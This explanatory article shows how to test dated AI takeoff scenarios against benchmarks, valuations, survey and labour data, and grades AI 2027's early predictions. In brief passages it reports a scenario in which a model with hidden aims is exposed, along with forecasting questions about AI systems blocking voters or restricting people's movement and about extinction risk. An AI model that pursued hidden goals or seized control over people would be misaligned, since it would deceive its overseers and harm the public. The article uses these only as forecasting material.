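# Testing AI takeoff predictions against observed trends: benchmarks, valuations and labour data

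## What a fast-takeoff scenario claims, and what testing one involves

AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating some research or work to far exceeding humans at nearly all of it. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will come and how long it will last. A *fast-takeoff scenario* describes, with dates, a takeoff that begins soon and lasts months or a few years. The best-known examples were published in 2024 and 2025 and put their main events in 2027, so some of their predictions for the period before then can already be checked against public figures, such as scores on AI tests, company revenues, share prices, interest rates, employment and national output. Some of these figures already provide strong evidence about whether the scenarios are right, while others will provide little for years.

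### Two meanings of takeoff

People use "takeoff" for two different events. One is a speed-up of AI research by AI itself, often called an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which are better at building the next ones. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in the scenario *AI 2027*, measure this speed-up with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for everything that slows research down, including the wait for experiments to run. However, it covers only better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its own pace, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up AI progress as a whole only about fivefold. A high multiplier also does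 not last forever. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after ten years, a company with a multiplier of 100 would run out in about five weeks.

The other event is explosive economic growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define it as a year in which gross world product, the combined output of all countries, exceeds 130% of its previous peak. That means growth of more than 30% in a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. They compare output with the previous peak so that a rebound from a crash doesn't count.

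Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument starts from a standard growth model in which output is Y = AK^β. K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A is total factor productivity, roughly the state of technology. The formula omits human labour because they assume AI can replace it, so investors can buy more labour just as they buy other capital. Research raises A, but with diminishing returns: the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−φ) × I^λ, where I is investment in research, φ reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ reflects how much extra investment speeds up research. If λ/φ + β is greater than 1, each rise in output leads to a more than proportional rise in the next round, and growth keeps accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ from work on the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so β has only to exceed 0.68, and it is usually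 assumed to be 1.

A second argument keeps technology, A, fixed and has investors keep adding AI workers. Growth then passes 30% a year if an AI that does one person's work costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of income that the economy saves. Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate that cost at $15,000, based on chip prices and a guess at how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, a savings rate of 20% would be enough. They still put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even. Regulation could hold it back, as could a shortage of land or energy, or a few essential tasks that machines can't do and everything else depends on.

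Either of these events could happen without the other. A company could speed up its own research tenfold but keep the resulting systems to itself, leaving world output unchanged for some time. The argument about cheap AI workers, meanwhile, does not involve accelerating research. Anyone testing a takeoff prediction therefore has to say which takeoff they mean, since ordinary growth in 2027 would not by itself refute an intelligence explosion.

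### Two fast scenarios and a slow rival

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to write *AI 2027*, which was published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. In early 2026 OpenBrain's AI speeds up its algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5, and by January 2027 a newer system raises this multiplier to 3. In March 2027 the company has a superhuman coder, an AI that does the job of the best human programmer on AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The multiplier rises only to 4, because coding was not the only bottleneck. It reaches 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. A superhuman AI researcher arrives in August. China steals one of the models, and a leaked memo about another model's hidden aims causes a political crisis, after which the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown"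 ending. In the race ending, artificial superintelligence, a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, extends the timeline in *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025), where most of the economy is automated by about 2029.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had arrived at a similar date in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, and then founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. The abstract of a talk he gave that September, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), summarises his reasoning. The computing power used for leading models and the efficiency of their algorithms each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, which together make a tenfold gain. He adds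 "unhobbling" gains, the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent. By his account, AI went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He argues that another jump of that size by 2027 would make AGI by then "strikingly plausible", and that hundreds of millions of AGIs could go on to automate AI research. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, also expected American electricity production to grow by tens of percent by the end of the decade, which can be checked against ordinary statistics. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) found the essay useful but noted how much of it rests on speculation and projection, which is fair. He extrapolates a few trends, and the weak point is the inference that ten times more effective computing power produces a smarter kind of worker.

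*AI as Normal Technology*, which sets out the main rival view, appeared two weeks after *AI 2027*, by coincidence. In the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit: invention (new methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the spread of use through society, and the changes to firms and laws that this requires). Electric power had little effect on measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they had rebuilt their factories around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same gap between access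 and use in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

A company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, which was not possible with dynamos. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that making a tool available is only deployment. Almost a year after ChatGPT got models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. That figure is from 2025 and describes consumers, so it can't settle how quickly firms will adopt AI when the gains are large, but it shows why user counts are a poor measure of economic effect.

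In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor insist that impacts will be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. When the *AI 2027* group asked them what the world will look like in 2027, they replied that it will look pretty much as it did in 2025, and they declined to write dated scenarios for 2035 or 2045. *AI 2027* is therefore easier to refute, because it could prove wrong at dozens of points. Hardly any test score could count against *AI as Normal Technology*, though a sudden change in output or in how firms work could. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it starts to improve its own design. They have also joined efforts to agree on indicators with the other side.

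### Scenarios, distributions and models

A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail. A probability distribution assigns probabilities to the dates on which an event might happen. A model is a set of equations that calculates dates from assumptions. The *AI 2027* group produced all three, and newspapers have confused them since.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to work through, even when a particular one is unlikely. Each added detail lowers the chance that the whole story comes true, so it makes sense to grade *AI 2027* by how fast events are moving along the path it describes, not by whether everything in it happened.

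The scenario's dates also need careful reading. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the date by which he gave it a 50% chance, was 2027 when drafting began in January 2024. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031 (both have moved since). The story kept 2027 because that was still the *mode*, the single most likely year. The median can fall after the mode when there is a long tail of possible later dates. Alexander, whose median was also later, suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

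Two versions of the model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, while Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for the model being mistaken or incomplete. A single model can also yield more than one date, because setting every input to its median may give a different answer from the median of thousands of runs with randomly drawn inputs. Several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind, which exaggerated the change.

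A missed date therefore has different implications for the scenario and for the individual forecasts. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, the scenario's dates will be wrong. Kokotajlo's forecast from April 2025 will have lost its most likely year, and Lifland's, which put less probability on dates that early, will be less affected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates that reality is moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027*, and its newer forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies chose to pause, events would slip past the forecast dates, but that would not show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

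### From computing power to national output

For a takeoff to reach the whole economy, several things must happen in sequence. Companies buy chips and build data centres. They use the extra computing power to train more capable AI, which speeds up AI research. Customers pay for the products. Employers change whom they hire and for what, and eventually national output grows faster. Two of these steps also feed back into earlier ones, since faster research brings more capable AI sooner and revenue pays for more chips. The fast scenarios depend above all on the research feedback loop. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the steps between a capable model and a changed workplace.

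Spending on data centres moves first, because companies have to build them before they can train models there. *AI 2027* puts the cost of the world's active AI computing power in 2026 at $1 trillion, with a peak draw of 38 gigawatts. Such spending is a *leading indicator*, meaning that it changes before the event it is used to predict, but it is weak evidence on its own because it reflects companies' expectations, which can be wrong. The same is true of share prices and interest rates, which could move before anything else if enough investors came to believe in a takeoff. Capability improves next, and outsiders can test a model within days of its release. Research speeds up at about the same time, but this happens inside the companies, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies report.

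Revenue takes somewhat longer to respond. In the scenario, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026. Employment is a *lagging indicator*, meaning it moves only after the event is under way. By late 2026 in the scenario, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, though AI has also created jobs. National output responds last because it includes every industry, even those AI has barely touched.

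This order of events makes the scenario hard to test. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its superhuman coder in-house, and in May 2027 officials in Washington are reassured that job losses are still some way off. OpenBrain releases a cheaper version to the public in July, and superintelligence follows five months later. Unemployment and output would show very little before the end, so flat figures for the first half of 2027 would fit a fast takeoff almost as well as a slow one. Test scores would change earlier, but they could rise quickly in either case. The speed-up of AI research would probably be the best evidence for telling the two apart, but it is also the hardest to observe from outside.

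### How a test proceeds

An *indicator* is a regularly measured quantity whose value we expect to differ between a fast and a slow scenario. Its strength as evidence depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if the fast scenario is true divided by its probability if a named rival is true. Suppose a revenue figure had a 60% chance under the fast scenario and a 20% chance under the rival. The ratio is 3, so the odds on the fast scenario triple. A reader who considered only those two scenarios and gave the fast one a 20% chance would now give it about 43%. A figure with a ratio near 1 should barely change the odds, however striking it is.

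*Uplift* and the *pace multiplier* are easy to confuse. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work, and the AI R&D progress multiplier is the uplift for algorithmic research. The pace multiplier is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed a scenario predicted, so 0.5 means progress is half as fast as predicted. Uplift can be high while the pace multiplier is low if the scenario predicted even faster progress.

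The claim has to be checkable before any of this arithmetic can be done. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is a small example of making one checkable. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and the post criticizes that prediction for being imprecise and lacking intermediate predictions. It then gives a definition precise enough for events to prove the prediction false, works out what would have to happen before 2027 for the prediction to be likely, and puts the chance at around 6%.

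A full test applies the same method on a larger scale. The tester names a fast scenario and at least one rival, picks indicators from several links of the chain, and writes down what to expect under each scenario by a given date, before the figures come in. Each new figure then gives a likelihood ratio against the rival and, where the fast scenario included a number for that indicator, a pace multiplier. The tester combines the ratios, with a discount for indicators that rise and fall together, such as revenue and data-centre spending, and repeats the exercise each year up to 2032. Some forecasts, such as even odds of explosive growth by 2100, will not resolve in time to inform decisions made now. For those, the tester has to rely on the forecasters' shorter-range record and the quality of their reasons.

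## Choosing indicators that separate fast from slow scenarios

A fast-takeoff scenario contains dozens of predictions, and most of them make poor tests. Some are too vague to check, and others describe things that sceptics also expect. Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock have proposed writing clusters of short-range questions whose answers give an early sign of which scenario is unfolding. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* explains why they wanted to combine scenarios with forecasts. Scenarios help people make sense of a complex problem, but nobody can prepare for all of them. Forecasts give the odds of particular outcomes, but they are less accurate for events further in the future.

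### Turning a claim into a question

The tester starts by listing every statement in the scenario that has a date or implies one. Aschenbrenner, for example, claims that American electricity production will grow by tens of percent by the end of the decade. Two people could look at the same statistics in 2031 and disagree about whether he was right, because he didn't say what counts as "tens of percent" or which year to measure from.

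The next step is to write a *resolution rule*, which fixes the data source, the date, the threshold and the treatment of awkward cases. For example, the answer could be yes if the US Energy Information Administration's first full-year figure for electricity generation in 2030 is at least 20% above its figure for 2023.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used interviews with experts to write 75 questions of this kind about the risks of AI. They compared several versions of each question, judging how well each version captured the expert's idea, how easy it was to settle and how much work it required of a forecaster. They looked for cases in which the rule would give the wrong answer. In the electricity example, a boom in electric cars could produce a yes that has little to do with AI, and data centres with their own generators could produce a false no if the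 chosen statistics omit them. They also moved thresholds when one answer would otherwise have been almost certain.

Their questions leave little to argue about, though the wording can look clumsy. One expert's worry that AI systems might take control of people's lives through administration became a question about several specific events by 2030. It resolves as yes if, for example, AI systems in some country stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months.

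The tester then writes down what the rival scenario predicts for the same quantity on the same date. This is often difficult, because people who expect slow change, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, publish fewer numbers. An official projection or a survey of economists can be used instead, but if that forecast turns out to be wrong, it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor.

If the predicted answer to a question is about the same under both scenarios, the tester drops the question. Before the figures come out, the tester publishes the remaining questions in a dated document, with the probability of each answer under each scenario. Otherwise it is too easy to adjust the rules afterwards. For example, if electricity production grew by 14%, supporters of the fast scenario could call that close enough to their prediction, while critics attributed the whole increase to electric cars.

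### The likelihood ratio

The probabilities in that document determine how much each answer will count. For an observation E, the likelihood ratio is

LR = P(E | fast scenario) / P(E | rival scenario)

where P(E | fast scenario) means the probability of E if the fast scenario is true. The odds on the fast scenario change by that factor:

odds after seeing E = odds before × LR

Suppose, for illustration, that electricity production has a 50% chance of passing the 20% growth threshold under the fast scenario and a 10% chance under the rival scenario. Passing the threshold would then have a likelihood ratio of 50/10 = 5. Someone who gave the fast scenario a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to odds of 5 to 4, which is about 56%. Not passing would have a ratio of 50/90, or about 0.56, and would lower the same person's probability to about 12%. Passing would therefore be much stronger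 evidence than not passing. If the threshold were 5% growth instead, the chances might be 95% and 75%, and passing would have a ratio of less than 1.3.

The likelihood ratio compares only the two scenarios the tester has chosen. If an outcome had a 1% chance under the fast scenario and a 0.1% chance under the rival, the ratio would be 10, but seeing that outcome would more naturally suggest that both scenarios were wrong. Checking the two probabilities before multiplying by the ratio helps to catch such cases.

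### What both sides expect

Much AI news has a ratio close to 1 because both sides expected it. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington, hosted a two-day workshop where people from the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. That November the two teams and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, a joint statement of what they all expected.

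The two teams agreed that AI would probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) within a few years. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would do so on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, the leading models of the time. A record score on one of those benchmarks therefore does little to separate the two views. A failure to reach such scores would not separate them either, because it would surprise both teams.

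They also agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029, and that it would spread through the economy gradually until *strong AGI* arrived. By this they meant AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and more cheaply. None of them expected it before 2029, so they all thought early 2029 would look basically like 2025, with people still employed to do most things.

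An ordinary early 2029 would refute the story in *AI 2027*, but not its authors' own forecasts. When they signed the statement, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. If an ordinary early 2029 had a 60% chance under their forecasts and a 97% chance under the rival view (again, illustrative numbers), the likelihood ratio would be about 0.6, only mild evidence against their forecasts.

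The Asterisk statement also shows where the two sides still differ. The *AI 2027* team treats scores on some research and programming tests as important evidence of how close AI research is to automation. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI could get superhuman scores on programming tests without being able to replace software engineers. The *AI 2027* team expects AI's unreliability at simple tasks to disappear within ten years and perhaps within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to last much longer. If AI does automate AI research, the *AI 2027* team expects progress to accelerate dramatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data or some other outside constraint to hold it back. Questions about these points could have ratios well away from 1, though some won't resolve until the 2030s. The two teams said they were working together on measures to distinguish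 their predicted futures.

### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

Most economists in the largest survey on the subject do not think rapid AI progress would soon show up in economic growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, questioned five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took about eight hours. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, few of whom took part, and only two of the economists came from the survey's "well-known" category. They weighted the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and region between those who took part and those who did not.

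Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the *slow* scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student does, and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the *moderate* scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
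- In the *rapid* scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and shortens years of research to months or days.

An ability counts only if AI can use it as cheaply and reliably as human professionals do. The scenarios don't assume that anyone has put these abilities to use.

Economists gave the slow scenario 38.6% on average, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, with 45.0% on slow and 12.6% on rapid. Everyone then forecast a range of economic statistics, first without assuming any scenario ("overall" in the table below) and then on the assumption that each scenario came true. These are the economists' median answers:

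| Quantity (US) | Recent figure | 2030, slow | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour productivity growth per year | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.5% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 8.0% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |
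| AI's share of electricity use | 1% | 2.3% | 7.4% | 8.0% | 15.0% |

Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The growth figures are averages over the five years before the date shown.

These would be large changes by ordinary standards. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would leave the economy about 25% larger in 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, reports that the United States last grew faster than 3.5% a year over a ten-year period in 1992–2001. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, about 10 million jobs, to AI. But no group's median came near the 30% annual growth that some economists have discussed. The highest was 5.3% a year by 2050, from the AI experts (the company and policy groups combined) under the rapid scenario.

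In their written explanations, economists said that electricity, cars and personal computers had taken decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stuck too closely to past figures, because the survey showed historical data prominently beside each question.

If the economists are right, GDP is a poor way to find out whether AI is advancing rapidly. Their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for growth to 2030 were 1.2% and 5.5% under the rapid scenario, and 1.0% and 4.0% overall, so the two ranges mostly overlap. When the researchers pooled the economists' forecasts, the standard deviation was 1.98 percentage points under the rapid scenario and 1.36 under the other two combined. If both distributions are treated as bell curves, centred on 3.4% and about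 2.4%, ordinary growth of 2.5% gives a rough likelihood ratio of 0.6 for the rapid scenario against the other two. That would lower a 14% probability of rapid progress only to about 9%.

On the explosive-growth view, investors can buy AI workers as they buy other capital, so growth of 2.5% would be almost impossible once AI that could do most work had been on sale for a few years. Ordinary growth would then mean that AI lacked those abilities. If tests showed that AI had them, the theory of explosive growth would be wrong. A prediction about growth therefore depends on two claims, one about what AI can do and one about how the economy responds, and the tester has to give a probability for each.

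The dates also matter, because the survey's growth figure for 2030 is an average over 2025–2029, while the rapid scenario only has to come true by the end of 2030. Even if growth jumped from 2.5% to 10% in the last of those five years, the average would be only 4%.

Two less familiar statistics in the table look more useful. Economists expect people to use generative AI in 24.2% of work hours in 2030 under the rapid scenario, three times the figure under the slow one, and the gap in AI's share of electricity use is about as wide. The medians don't show how much the forecasts overlap, so these statistics may separate the scenarios less well than the gaps suggest. Both are also harder to measure than GDP.

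The survey also suggests that better evidence about what AI can do would resolve little of economists' disagreement about growth, and that evidence on how quickly firms turn capable AI into extra output would resolve more. Karger and colleagues attributed about 80% of the variation in growth forecasts for 2030 to individual economists' own uncertainty, 16.1% to disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario, and only 0.3% to disagreement about which scenario would occur. The economist Tom Cunningham, by contrast, had argued that people disagree mainly about AI. Some of the 16.1% could support him, because two economists may both have accepted the rapid scenario but pictured quite different AI systems.

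### Objections to the three scenarios

Critics objected to the three-scenario question before the economists' survey was published. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that survey, had used similar scenarios in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts. Critics complained that respondents could not answer "none of these". Even the slow scenario includes AI that does half of all one-day freelance programming jobs and robots that unload dishwashers in some homes, so someone who expected less had to choose it anyway. The label "slow" may also have led people to treat that scenario as the least that could happen.

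One of the panel report's authors replied that the question asked for the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower and the rapid one anything faster. He agreed that the report should have said this and promised to add it. Karger and colleagues likewise treat their three scenarios as covering every possibility. Their 38.6% is therefore not the probability that AI will be able to do everything in the slow description. The rapid scenario includes both AI that barely meets its description and full superintelligence, so we can infer little from the forecast of 3.5% growth about what economists would expect from superintelligence alone.

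The other objection was that the report misdescribed its numbers. The panel's survey had asked what percentage of its members would choose each scenario in 2030, but the report presented the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. An answer of 30% could come from someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", or from someone who sees a 30% chance of a takeoff so obvious that everyone chooses it and otherwise expects nobody to. The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about a future panel, saying there may be no other agreed way to score the answers in 2030. That is a fair reason, but some respondents had probably misread the question, and rewording the report can't fix their answers.

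The economists' survey instead asked for the probability that each scenario would be the *most common choice* of an expert panel in 2030, so the 14.0% is the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", not of rapid progress itself. Suppose an economist thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress had been rapid and 10% of the time if it had not. That economist would answer 14% if they thought the chance of rapid progress was only 5%, since 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%. These error rates are invented, but when an event is unlikely, even a small chance of a false alarm can account for most of the answer.

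### Conditional trees

The procedure so far starts from claims a scenario already contains. Forecasters can also start from the distant outcome and look for earlier events that would change people's minds about it, using *conditional trees*, the method McCaslin and colleagues tested for the same institute. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of the outcome, then for events that would change it substantially and that each have at least a 10% chance of happening. The expert picks a few, usually one for each of several dates, and says what the probability of the outcome would be if each happened. Question writers turn the events into questions with resolution rules, and other forecasters estimate how likely each event is and how much it would change their own probability of the outcome.

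The researchers then rank the questions by *value of information*, the average change in belief that an answer is expected to cause, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. This can produce a different ranking from the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone gives a takeoff by 2035 a 20% chance. Question A is equally likely to be answered yes or no, and would move that estimate to 30% or 10%. Question B has only a 1% chance of a yes, which would move the estimate to 90%, while a no would leave it at just over 19%. A yes to B has a likelihood ratio of 36, against about 1.7 for a yes to A. But A will change the estimate by 10 percentage points whatever the answer, while B will change it by only 1.4 on average. A is therefore more useful to watch, because a yes to B almost certainly won't happen. McCaslin and colleagues measure the size of a change more technically, using the Kullback–Leibler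 divergence, and report each question's value as the percentage of the forecaster's uncertainty that it would remove.

They tried the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of the resulting questions alongside popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Some popular questions, such as one on whether a computer will pass a version of the Turing test, scored close to zero. Even the highest absolute values were small. Knowing the answer to the best interview question would remove about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and knowing the revenue from deep learning would remove 1.7%.

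Small samples make the rankings unreliable. A single forecaster with a strong opinion could push a question to the top, and for every question at least one forecaster would have learned little or nothing from the answer. The concerned experts, who put the risk of extinction at about 17% on average, favoured different questions from the sceptical superforecasters, who put it at 0.25%. To check their selection process, the researchers included a question about AI making purchases by itself, picked at random from those that had scored badly in a first round, and the experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030.

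A tester could apply the method to takeoff by replacing extinction with, say, a year of 30% growth by 2040, and asking people on each side which events before 2029 would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview, because the full process took a lot of work. The institute has also posted the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast them separately and in combination. The first questions resolve around 2030, when the researchers could check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would.

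## Measuring how fast reality moves against a dated scenario

The AI Futures Project filled *AI 2027* with dated predictions so that people could check them early, and in 2026 it graded the scenario twice. The first grading, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), came out in February and describes a method with four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how the future will go.
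2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or going in a different direction entirely. If they are roughly on track, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario.
4. Make the forecast for the remaining years faster or slower to match.

The pace multiplier from step 3 is meaningful only if events are following the scenario's path, just faster or slower. The four steps include no rule for deciding when events have left that path, so graders have to use their own judgment.

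### The arithmetic of one prediction

When a predicted event has already happened, its pace multiplier is

pace = (predicted date − publication date) / (actual date − publication date)

*AI 2027* came out at the start of April 2025. In its scenario, the leading AI company reaches a valuation of $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so the multiplier is 2/6, or about 0.33.

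The project's own grade for valuation was 0.44. The difference could come entirely from how one reads "June". The scenario appeared on 3 April, which was 59 days before 1 June, 88 days before 30 June and about 181 days before the start of October, so the multiplier can be anything from 0.33 to 0.49. All predictions that fall due soon after publication have this problem, because an error of a few weeks matters much more over two months than over two years.

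Valuations also move in jumps, because a private company gets a new official price only when investors buy shares. By the spring of 2026, Lifland thought valuations were roughly back on trend, close to the scenario's $1 trillion for April. Anyone who had treated 0.44 as a steady speed would have been badly wrong within months.

If the predicted value has not been reached yet, the grader can find the date when the scenario reached today's actual value and use that as the predicted date. This requires a curve between the scenario's dated points, which the grader often has to draw.

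### The February 2026 grading

The first grading covered 15 numerical predictions and used figures up to the end of 2025. These were the main results:

| Indicator | In *AI 2027* | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two versions of the curve | | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
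| Highest valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Uplift in AI research | Rising through 2025 | About the level assumed for the start | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Several predictions | | Mostly on pace |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real faults in software. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score rose only to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points instead of 13. Respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 were also too optimistic. They expected 88% by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%.

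The same respondents were accurate or too cautious on some other tests. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were too cautious about OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (a forecast of 60% against a score of 72.6%), and about the hacking test Cybench, where their forecast was 20 points too low. A scenario's grade on benchmarks can therefore depend a lot on which benchmark its writers picked. OpenAI has since said that SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good test of leading models, partly because some of its problems are faulty.

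The result for time horizons depends on which curve represents the scenario. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. AI Futures Project compared them with a typical run of its April 2025 model, in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and got a multiplier of 1.04. But the graph the project had published contained an error, and the multiplier against that curve is 0.66. The project thinks its newer model would have given a multiplier between the two.

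The choice of model will matter even more for the next grading, because the two models give very different figures for the same scenario at the end of 2026. In the old model's typical run, AI can by then complete tasks that take about three working weeks (roughly 120 hours), at 80% success. In a run of the newer model, which the project tuned by hand to match the speed of *AI 2027*, it can complete tasks that take about a working year (roughly 2,000 hours).

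Revenue and valuation together averaged 0.80, which implies about 1.16 for revenue. The main uncertainty about computing power was the size of the largest training run. The project's best guess was that no company had trained a model with much more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but companies publish so little about this that the guess could easily be wrong.

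To get an overall figure, the project combined the predictions within each category, then took the mean or median of the categories. This gave 58–66%, which it summarised as roughly 65%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them are about computing power. If those seven averaged 95%, for example, the other eight would have to average less than 60% for the overall mean to be 75%.

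The project prefers the lower figure, 65%, because it is mainly uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and it can measure capability directly. That is a good reason to give computing power less weight. Still, the figure depends on how the grades are averaged, and another reasonable method gives 84% from the same grades.

The project also reviewed the scenario's descriptions of the world in 2025 and judged most of them on pace. AI companies started advertising agents that could do errands such as booking a trip, and few people used them. Coding agents were more successful, as in the scenario, although people didn't give them much work through Slack or Teams. The clearest mistake in *AI 2027* was putting OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The project estimated the real lead among the top American companies at two months or less.

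### The August 2026 regrading

By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%, depending on which indicators were included and how they were combined. Part of the increase came from real events, such as the recovery in valuations. But AI Futures Project had also removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and it left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. It also split its single estimate of uplift into two, one for public AI systems and one for those inside the companies.

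The February and August headline figures do not measure the same thing, because the August figure leaves out old predictions. There is a case for dropping them, since the aim is to find out how fast AI is moving now. One of those dropped was the SWE-bench score, which was among the worst results in February. A fairer comparison would apply the August list to the February data, or at least give the August result with and without the old predictions.

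The worst numerical error in August was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the chosen survey. The project wondered whether it should have picked a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. Readers objected that people who work on AI are bad judges of how much everyone else thinks about it. The project accepted that outsiders with nothing else to go on should trust the survey over the project's impressions. It had a better argument for leaving this indicator out of the pace estimate, which is that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves.

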